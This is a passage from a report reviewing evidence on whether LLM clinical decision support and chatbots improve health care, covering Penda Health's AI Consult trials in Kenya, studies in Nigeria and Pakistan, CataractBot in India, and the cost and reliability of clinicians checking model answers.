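No study has measured whether chatbots change when, where or whether people in India seek care. People who fear that chatbots keep patients away from doctors, and people who hope that chatbots send patients to doctors sooner, are relying on anecdotes, surveys of trust, and trials in other countries that measured other outcomes.

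A large Indian service such as ARMMAN could run such a study by offering its chatbot to some new subscribers at once and to others, chosen at random, three months later. Nurses who didn't know which group a woman was in would phone her, ask about any symptoms, and judge whether she had needed care. They would record whether she got it, how soon, where, and what medicines she took. ARMMAN's subscribers are pregnant women and mothers, so the men with chest pain would need a separate study.

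The study would have to be large but could be done. Suppose 60 per cent of people who need care now get it within a week, and a chatbot lowers this to 55 per cent. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group who needed care. If one subscriber in five needed care during the study, each group would need about 7,650 subscribers, or 15,300 altogether. ARMMAN's WhatsApp channel already has about 20 times that many.

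## Whether model assistance improves the care health workers give

A health worker can supply much of the information the Oxford participants left out. She can ask when a headache began, take the patient's temperature and record both before she consults a model. The most detailed research on whether patients then get better care comes from Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi that handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a non-physician with a three-year diploma who is allowed to diagnose and prescribe.

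### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, is clinical decision support built into the electronic record. Each time the clinical officer finishes a field in her notes during the visit, such as the main complaint, the test orders or the medicines, the software sends everything she has typed to GPT-4o, together with Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of what should trigger an alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

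The officer sees the model's feedback in one of three colours, but the patient does not see it. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues, although she can still leave her plan unchanged.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one yellow alert in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert required someone to measure and enter his heart rate, and Njeri had to be able to use a stethoscope to act on it.

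Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the advice right. In the first version, released in February 2024, officers had to press a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda later tried checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the treatment and were uncomfortable changing it. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but Penda made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because officers start to ignore alerts that appear too often.

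### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors scored a random sample of 5,666 records for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than those without it.

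These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 29 per cent of records with the tool, compared with about 35 per cent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent.

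During the software's introductory month, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic officers to coach their colleagues and showed each officer how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. In the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them, the share stayed at about 40 per cent.

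Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert also fell over the weeks, from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers were learning from the tool to avoid mistakes. The officers may also have learned what to write in the notes to avoid an alert.

The error counts are less reliable than the size of the study suggests. Two doctors reading the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance (kappa scores of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewers and employed several of the researchers. The study also found no clear benefit in what patients reported. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the comparison group said they were no better, a difference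 that could be due to chance. About six in ten patients hadn't answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, designed their trial to measure patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research staff phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event or death.

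Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, this means roughly a 23 per cent lower risk with the tool, but the data are compatible with effects from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped patients, but a very large benefit or a large increase in failures is unlikely.

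The records were again better when officers had the tool. In the 2,000 that the panel read, the odds that it judged the diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or at managing high blood pressure or malnutrition.

The model cost $0.04 per patient. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, so this saving alone more than covered the cost of the model. But Agweyu and colleagues added this comparison after the trial, and the $0.04 doesn't include the record system, the computers or any coaching.

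The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in many of the same clinics. If the researchers reassigned officers to groups, some in the comparison group had recently used the tool for weeks and may have kept habits they learned from it. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could talk about cases. Either kind of carryover would make the tool look less useful than it was. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and that two investigators hold Penda stock options.

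### Why the adjusted result reverses the raw one

NPR correctly reported a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, also correct, of 2.2 per cent with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, which look like a slight increase.

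The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups ended up with very different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The table uses made-up numbers for two clinics to show how this can reverse a result.

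| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because three quarters of the patients treated with it went to the clinic where failure is more common. This is Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the results.

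Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but something like this probably caused it. Their estimates favour the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which is weaker evidence than it seems because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### How many patients a trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues designed their study to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1. They would have needed roughly 39,000 patients, four times as many as they enrolled, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 23 per cent reduction, with the same allowance for similarities among patients seen by the same officer.

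Death and hospital admission matter more to patients but are rarer still. There were 14 such cases in the group with the tool and 17 in the other, or about one in every 300 patients overall. Detecting a 25% drop in that rate would take about 125,000 patients, even without the allowance for similarities. PATH, the trial's sponsor, commissioned two outside academics to do a similar calculation after the first safety review. They also concluded that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and PATH decided not to extend the trial.

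An independent review linked none of the serious events to the tool, but the trial was also too small to rule out rare harms that would still be important in a country the size of India. If the tool had caused one extra death for every 5,000 patients, the trial would have been expected to include about one such death, which nobody could have distinguished from chance.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

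The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92 per cent as safe and appropriate, 4 per cent as neutral and 4.2 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate. *IyàwóBench* (2026) reports that an earlier safety review in 16 Kenyan clinics found 7.8 per cent of a model's recommendations harmful, though the two reviews probably looked at different kinds of output.

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 per cent and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The panel judged 71.6 per cent of these decisions unjustified. Most of the unjustified decisions must have involved safe, appropriate advice that an officer didn't fully follow. Only 82 of the 1,000 alerts were neutral or worse, and officers fully followed only 195. Even if all of these cases were among the 716 unjustified decisions, at least 439 others would remain.

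This could help explain why the tool did so little for patients, since an officer who ignores a correct warning gives the same care she would have given without it. In the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the alerts were not yet displaying reliably.

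Officers may have had better reasons than the panel could see, since the record might not mention that the patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it. Some officers told Korom and colleagues that the tool flagged injections in red even after they had noted that the patient was vomiting up every tablet. Njeri said the advice helped her about half the time and was seldom wrong.

The alerts show how often officers neglected good advice, but they contain too little bad advice to show how often officers would catch it. Trials such as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examine that question.

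### A study in Nigeria with doctors and laboratory tests

A written record contains only what the health worker noticed and chose to write down. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) therefore had a doctor examine the same patients. They studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. The 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma.

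The worker examined the patient and drafted a plan, GPT-4 commented on it as a supervising doctor might, and the worker revised it. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently. Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms suggested them. The doctor compared the worker's two plans with her own, without knowing which one the model had influenced. In the first few weeks, a software error kept the order of the plans from being random, so the doctors' ratings cover only the later patients.

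After reading the comments, the workers changed the prescription for 54 per cent of patients, the diagnosis for 41 per cent and the tests for 33 per cent. They said the model had helped them give better care in 95 per cent of visits. The doctors saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64 per cent of the first drafts and 63 per cent of the revised plans. The share of plans that left out a medicine the patient needed fell from 38 to 36 per cent, but useless tests became more common.

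The laboratory results show what the workers missed. The table shows who would have ordered a test for the patients with a known result.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested by worker alone | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested by worker with model | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested by doctor | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition | 560 | 339 | 400 |
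| Of these, tested by worker alone | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested by worker with model | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested by doctor | 129 | 11 | 16 |

With the model's help, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They found almost no additional cases. The one malaria case they no longer detected was missed because a worker deleted the test and kept the drug, although the model's advice was to confirm malaria with a test before treating it.

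The doctors also seem to have been an imperfect standard, so a model that disagrees with them will sometimes be right. According to the table, they would have tested only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, and they missed more malaria than the workers did.

To find out why the advice helped so little, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the model's recommendations, which averaged 3.8 per patient. Of these, 53 per cent would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's and 35 per cent would have moved it further away. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58 per cent of those they followed brought them closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's notes on the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the worker's, its advice about tests improved somewhat. It still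 made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the doctor's plan, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

Abaluck and colleagues conclude in the World Bank's version of the paper that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write more mildly that models can modestly improve some aspects of care. The stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the clinical results alone, because priority also depends on cost, and a tool that costs a few cents could be worthwhile even if it rarely helps. To support that conclusion, they cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one doctor to a public clinic improved both care and patients' health. A government that can fund either a doctor or model support, but not both, therefore has better evidence for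 funding the doctor.

The study also provides little evidence on whether patients would have recovered sooner, because all of them got the doctor's treatment. The workers knew this, and might have considered the advice more carefully if they had been responsible for the result. They also saw many patients outside their normal work and would have referred 77 per cent of them to a doctor.

### Written cases in Pakistan

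The largest gains from a model come from a trial that used written cases instead of patients. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for 58 doctors in Pakistan, who had all first been trained to use models. Each had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases, listing possible diagnoses, giving the evidence for and against each, and choosing the next steps. Doctors with access to a model scored 71.4 per cent on average, and those with only their usual resources scored 42.6 per cent. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

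The trial's report concludes that doctors need training in AI. This may be true, but both groups had the training, so the trial tested only the effect of access to a model. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so some of them must have rejected or overlooked good answers, much as Penda's officers did with red alerts.

### Why the measures disagree

A written case already contains the findings that matter, and usually little else. In a clinic, someone has to notice that a child is breathing fast, count the breaths and type in the number before a model can use it. Written cases therefore test reasoning only after the hardest part of the work, collecting the findings, has been done.

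Reviewing patient records comes closer to assessing real care, but good notes can raise the grades as well as good decisions. AI Consult checks the record and flags whatever is missing, and reviewers grade the same record. By the end of the 2025 study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) points out that busy clinicians often write down only the next step, so a model's comments may lead them to record things they already meant to do. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the records instead of doctors, the measured reduction in treatment errors grew from 13 to 22 per cent, perhaps because a model gives higher grades to notes that another model has shaped.

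Better notes can't explain all of the improvement at Penda, because reviewers also found fewer wrong medicines. But in the Nigerian study, the error rate depended heavily on who reviewed the care. Academic physicians who read the records of 59 selected patients found errors in 63 per cent of the first drafts and 48 per cent of the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the same patients found errors in 93 and 90 per cent, respectively.

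Much of this gap came from patients with high blood pressure. The researchers had told the model to treat blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of serious heart disease. But in one example, its advice on a patient with a painful leg began with her reading of 163/107 and included a warning that the painkiller naproxen could raise it further. An academic physician might reasonably give this advice credit for preventing a stroke in ten years' time, while a doctor who has met the patient may reasonably doubt that she will take tablets every day for something she can't feel.

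Patient outcomes matter most, but in primary care they respond only weakly to the quality of treatment, because most colds, rashes and upset stomachs get better whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented treatment errors in about 7 per cent of visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the failure rate would fall by 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.35 percentage points. From a starting rate of 2 per cent, that is a worthwhile reduction of about a sixth, but it is too small for the 2026 trial to detect. The trial's results are therefore compatible both with the improvement in the records and with no benefit to patients.

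Some outcomes can be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9 per cent of patients who got an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who got only appropriate ones. A patient who expects an antibiotic and doesn't get one may look for it elsewhere, so a tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could appear to make patients less satisfied. Also, 14 days is too short for better control of blood pressure or diabetes to show up in these figures.

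### Indian public clinics

The Indian workers most like Penda's clinical officers are the community health officers at sub-centres and the doctors at primary health centres. Comments on prescriptions are of little use to ASHAs, and ASHABot answers their questions instead.

Penda's patients already got better care than most Indians get at a public clinic. Its officers have regular audits and an on-site laboratory, and an earlier set of automatic reminders had raised their adherence to guidelines from about 40 per cent to over 90. There are more errors for a tool to prevent where care is worse, which is the best reason to expect larger benefits in India. Agweyu and colleagues make the same point about poorer and less digitised clinics.

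But a worse clinic is also less able to use the tool. AI Consult only works if someone types up the visit, and Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, note that frontline workers in poor countries often keep no records. Even at Penda, some officers used to write their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and had to change this habit before the alerts could help. The tool can also slow visits down. In Penda's 2025 study, officers with the tool spent about three and a half minutes longer on each visit, which is nearly as long as an entire visit lasted when Das and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to providers in rural Madhya Pradesh. The later trial found almost no difference in time, so the delay may shrink with practice.

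Effort may be harder to change. The doctors in Madhya Pradesh already knew more than they applied in the public clinic. A reminder might prompt them to ask another question, but Penda's officers ignored much of the good advice they got even though their employer monitored and coached them. A state health department that installed the software without the coaching would probably get results like those of Penda's first month.

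The model itself would be cheap. A primary health centre that saw 40 patients a day for 300 days would pay $480 a year at Penda's price. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they would probably make fewer of the unhelpful suggestions that Abaluck and colleagues counted, but they would still have only the information the worker had entered.

Indian researchers have tested an older kind of decision support. *Assessing a multicomponent quality improvement strategy for chronic care of cardiovascular diseases* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 410 heart and stroke patients at four public and private hospitals. Half got a package that combined decision-support software for their doctors with a care coordinator, patient education, text reminders and regular feedback to staff. After about 15 months, 58 per cent of patients with coronary heart disease in that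 group were taking the recommended drugs, compared with 32 per cent of those receiving usual care. For stroke patients, the figures were 77 and 32 per cent, but patients with heart failure saw no such gain. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the software, and it was too small to show whether the package reduced heart attacks or strokes.

A trial of model assistance in Indian clinics could be more informative if it measured a more common outcome than treatment failure. Blood pressure control is a good candidate, because high blood pressure is widespread, easy to measure and treatable with cheap drugs. If a model raised the share of patients with high blood pressure who had it under control after six months from 30 to 36 per cent, researchers could detect the difference with about 2,900 patients, using the same allowance for clustering as the Penda trial. They could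 randomise community health officers within each district, so that the groups with and without the model had similar mixes of clinics. A third group could receive the coaching and feedback without the model, to show how much of the benefit depends on the model.

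## Whether scarce clinicians can check what the model says

Penda's clinical officers judge the model's advice with the patient in the room. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has nobody to do this, so many doctors and developers want a clinician to review the chatbot's answers remotely. Supporters of open access object that India is short of clinicians who could do this. The strength of their objection depends on how long each check takes and how many mistakes the clinicians catch.

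### How CataractBot works

The best-documented Indian service with an expert in the loop is CataractBot, which Microsoft Research built with Sankara Eye Hospital in Bengaluru. It answers questions from cataract surgery patients and the relatives who look after them. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service handles a message.

Suppose a patient asks on WhatsApp, in Kannada, when she can wash her hair after the operation. Software translates her question into English and classifies it as medical. (Questions about schedules or insurance go to the hospital's patient coordinators instead of a doctor.) The software then finds the three most relevant passages in the hospital's documents, GPT-4 writes an answer from them, and the software translates the answer into Kannada. She gets the reply in about ten seconds, with a question mark beside it to show that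 nobody has checked it yet.

The patient's surgeon receives the question, the answer and the names of the source documents, all in English. The bot asks him whether the answer is accurate and complete. If he taps "yes", the question mark on her phone turns into a green tick. If he taps "no", she sees a red cross and a request to wait. He types a correction, which can be rough, and GPT-4 merges it with the original answer and sends her the result. He doesn't see the merged version, which spares him a second check. If he hasn't responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor, and after six hours both doctors get reminders.

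Each evening a senior surgeon reviews the day's corrections and chooses which to add to the hospital's documents, so that the next patient who asks gets the better answer.

The designers considered holding back every answer until a doctor approved it. Hospital staff warned that patients would then phone repeatedly or search online, so the bot answers first and the doctor checks later. The patient may therefore act on a wrong answer before the correction arrives.

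### Delays and corrections at the hospital

In a pilot between November 2023 and January 2024, 49 patients and relatives used the bot, and six members of staff checked its answers. A check arrived after 163 minutes on average. One relative pointed out that eye drops were due every two hours, so an answer that took longer than that was useless.

Checking took little time, with one doctor estimating 15 to 20 seconds per question. The checks were delayed because the doctors were operating or seeing patients, and they often caught up at lunch or after four in the afternoon. One had more than 5,000 unread WhatsApp messages, which made the bot's messages easy to overlook.

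In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed 318 users over 24 weeks while five doctors and two coordinators checked the chatbot's answers. The average delay was almost the same, at 160 minutes. The table shows what the staff did with the answers, using counts from *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025).

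| The bot's reply | Total | Approved | Marked wrong or incomplete | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question, bot gave an answer | 1,150 | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
| Medical question, bot said it didn't know | 118 | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Practical question, bot gave an answer | 406 | 266 | 62 | 78 |
| Practical question, bot said it didn't know | 123 | 16 | 62 | 45 |

Overall, the staff approved 75 per cent of replies and rejected 18 per cent. When the bot did answer a medical question, doctors rejected about one answer in ten. Few of the rejected answers contained invented information, since a manual search found only five hallucinations in the whole deployment. Doctors mostly added missing information.

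Many of the doctors' factual corrections reflected personal preference, so a rejected answer is not always wrong. One doctor approved the bot's advice to wait ten days before washing the hair, but another changed the same advice to two weeks. After the senior surgeon added the correction, the bot sometimes gave ten days, sometimes two weeks and sometimes "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences.

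The corrections improved the service. Staff approved 66 per cent of replies in the first four weeks and 85 per cent in the last four. But adding answers to the collection can spread a reviewer's mistake. During the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it.

The staff dealt with almost every medical question but ignored 23 per cent of the practical ones. Many of those came from families who kept asking what time the next day's operation would be. An answer specific to one patient couldn't go into the collection, so it didn't reduce the coordinators' future work.

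The 1,268 medical questions averaged fewer than eight a day for the whole hospital. Sankara performs more than 50 cataract operations a day, so if it operates six days a week, the bot reached only about one surgery patient in 27. If all of them had used it at the same rate, they would have sent roughly 200 medical questions a day. At 20 seconds for each check and another 1.6 minutes for each correction, reviewing the answers would have taken the doctors just under two hours a day in total. A hospital with a team of eye surgeons can spare that time, but a primary health centre may have one doctor or none, and its patients ask about everything from fevers to family planning.

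### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

A doctor's approval protects a patient only if the doctor would have noticed an error. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine surgeons from Sankara's hospitals in Jaipur and Hyderabad answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average, and checking a draft took 28. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, considered 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts.

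Starting from a draft was therefore faster and apparently safer than writing alone. But Sharma and colleagues didn't include unedited drafts in the comparison, so they can't tell how much the surgeons' checking contributed. The surgeons changed only 24 per cent of the drafts, and those took about as long as writing a new answer. They saved time only on the drafts they left alone, which is also where any missed mistakes would be. One surgeon tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he let through advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

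Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting some. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 American primary care doctors reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Ninety per cent of the doctors described the drafts as trustworthy. If Indian reviewers did no better, they would miss 20 of every 30 bad answers from a chatbot, even if they checked every answer it gave. For a chatbot that gave 30 bad answers per thousand, 20 per thousand would therefore remain.

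Doctors trained to evaluate a model's output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given unaltered suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points.

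Doctors in the trial's comparison group had the model's error-free advice, although a summary in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* of a talk by Qazi, one of Pakistan's researchers in this field, describes them as unassisted. The trial therefore shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, not that they would do better without a model. In another Pakistani trial, doctors with no model scored only 43 per cent. Qazi also describes a continuing trial of a nudge meant to adjust how far doctors trust the model. If the nudge is a warning beside doubtful answers, it will work only as well as the software can identify them.

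In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 real patient records from Penda's clinics. The records dated from July to September 2024, when clinical officers still had to press a button to get the model's advice. The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 records (7.8 per cent), 37 of them with a major safety concern. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine. The officer's final notes fully reflected the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly reflected it in 42, or 58 per cent in total.

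The model also reduced some risks that the officers had created themselves. Reviewers identified a risk in 666 of the officers' original notes and judged that the model's advice had lessened or removed it in 118, or 18 per cent. The study's abstract describes these risks as "fully mitigated", but its detailed results include partial improvements. Officers therefore seem to have followed harmful advice more readily than they used good advice to fix their own mistakes. But some may have planned the harmful treatment anyway, in which case the notes overstate how often the model misled them. If the risks were about equally serious, the tool removed more than it added. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice, and the later review of red alerts found only 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate.

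Some of the model's errors at Penda were easy to spot, such as expanding "FGC", the officers' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It is much harder to notice when the model recommends a plausible drug that doesn't suit the patient.

### What makes errors easier to catch

Specialists who can examine the evidence themselves can do better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with the help of an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those cases, they adopted the AI's error and their diagnosis got worse, but overall the AI improved their diagnoses more often than it worsened them. The opposite happened in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. Wrong AI advice led them to give up a correct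 judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, while correct advice led them to drop a wrong one in only 29. Time pressure didn't make them give up correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* could look at the slide, and they had made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. A doctor who checks a chatbot usually has only the patient's message and the model's reply. A woman might write that she has a bad headache without mentioning that it came on within seconds. If nobody asks about the onset, the model's advice to rest in a dark room may look reasonable to the doctor, because the exchange doesn't show that the headache was sudden.

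People also leave more of an AI's errors in place when fixing them takes extra effort, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). CataractBot lets doctors approve an answer with one tap, but to reject one they must type a correction, often on a phone between operations. A service could reduce this extra effort by letting doctors reject an answer with one tap and having someone else write the correction.

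Explanations and references give clinicians only limited help in spotting bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in western Kenya of a tool for newborn wards. The tool links each recommendation to a page of the national guidelines, and staff can't continue until they have accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation. Senior doctors who assessed 118 recommendations found that 96 per cent of the references were correct, but only 75 per cent of the recommendations were fully correct and 10 per cent were wrong. Many of the faults concerned doses for extremely premature babies. A nurse who followed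 the link would usually find a genuine passage, which might reassure her about a dose that was wrong for that baby. Kuria and colleagues didn't measure how often staff accepted wrong recommendations, so we don't know whether the compulsory check protected anyone.

Any service that relies on reviewers could measure how often they catch errors by occasionally slipping in answers with known mistakes, as Biro and colleagues did. It would have to make sure the planted answers never reached a patient.

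### What it would cost to check every answer

Rutunda and colleagues compared models with Rwandan clinicians and recorded what each answer cost. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, a nurse's $3.80 and a general practitioner's $5.43. The experts who rated the answers earned $9.17 per assessment. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the experts' fee.

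By the same calculation, checking the model's answers for India's roughly one million ASHAs would cost about $230 million a year, assuming 250 working days (1,000,000 × 250 × $0.917). Generating the answers would cost about $1 million. At roughly Rs 90 to the dollar and the salary assumed earlier, the checking would cost nearly twice as much as filling every vacant doctor's post at rural primary health centres.

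That figure is probably much too high for a simple check. The Rwandan experts scored each answer on 11 measures, whereas CataractBot's doctors only had to say yes or no. Paying 92 cents for the 28 seconds the Indian surgeons needed would amount to $118 an hour, far more than a public doctor in India earns. Doctors' time is a better measure of the burden. The table assumes that a full-time reviewer works 2,000 hours a year. The two-minute column allows for questions outside the doctor's specialty or answers that need more thought.

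| Answers to check in a year | Doctors needed at 28 seconds each | Doctors needed at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 (ASHABot's questions in 2025) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 250 million (one a working day from every ASHA) | 970 | 4,200 |
| 1.2 billion (five from each of nine million patients a fortnight) | 4,700 | 20,000 |

One doctor working part of the week could have checked everything ASHABot wrote in 2025. Even a national service for ASHAs would need fewer reviewers than there are vacant doctor posts at rural primary health centres, though it would compete with those centres for the same doctors. The shortage of clinicians therefore doesn't rule out checking answers to health workers, but it is a much stronger objection to checking answers to the public. Checking those would take twenty thousand doctors, half as many as worked in India's primary health centres in 2023, and they would have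 to work nights as well.

Having clinicians check drafts may also save less time than supporters hope. The Indian surgeons were answering routine questions about one operation, whereas American hospitals have tried using AI to draft doctors' replies to all kinds of messages, with mixed results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, found that in real use clinicians nearly always had to edit them and didn't consistently save time. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used only 19 per cent of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to messages that needed none, which gave the staff more to read. A study of 146,000 conversations, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*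 (2026), concluded that editing a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch.

### Checking a sample

Far fewer checks are needed to show how often a service makes serious mistakes. If a share *p* of its answers contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *n* at 3,000, the chance is just under 5 per cent. Reviewers who find no serious error in 3,000 random answers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Whenever reviewers find no serious errors, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of answers read.

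At two minutes each, 3,000 checks take 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for one doctor. A chatbot with 100 million users needs no larger sample than one with 100,000. This is the strongest reply to the claim that oversight can't keep up with chatbots.

But the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they miss two thirds, as the American doctors did, finding none in 3,000 answers only shows that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below about 1 in 1,000, they would have to find none in 9,000. Two doctors reading each answer separately would catch more errors, though both will tend to miss the same well-written ones.

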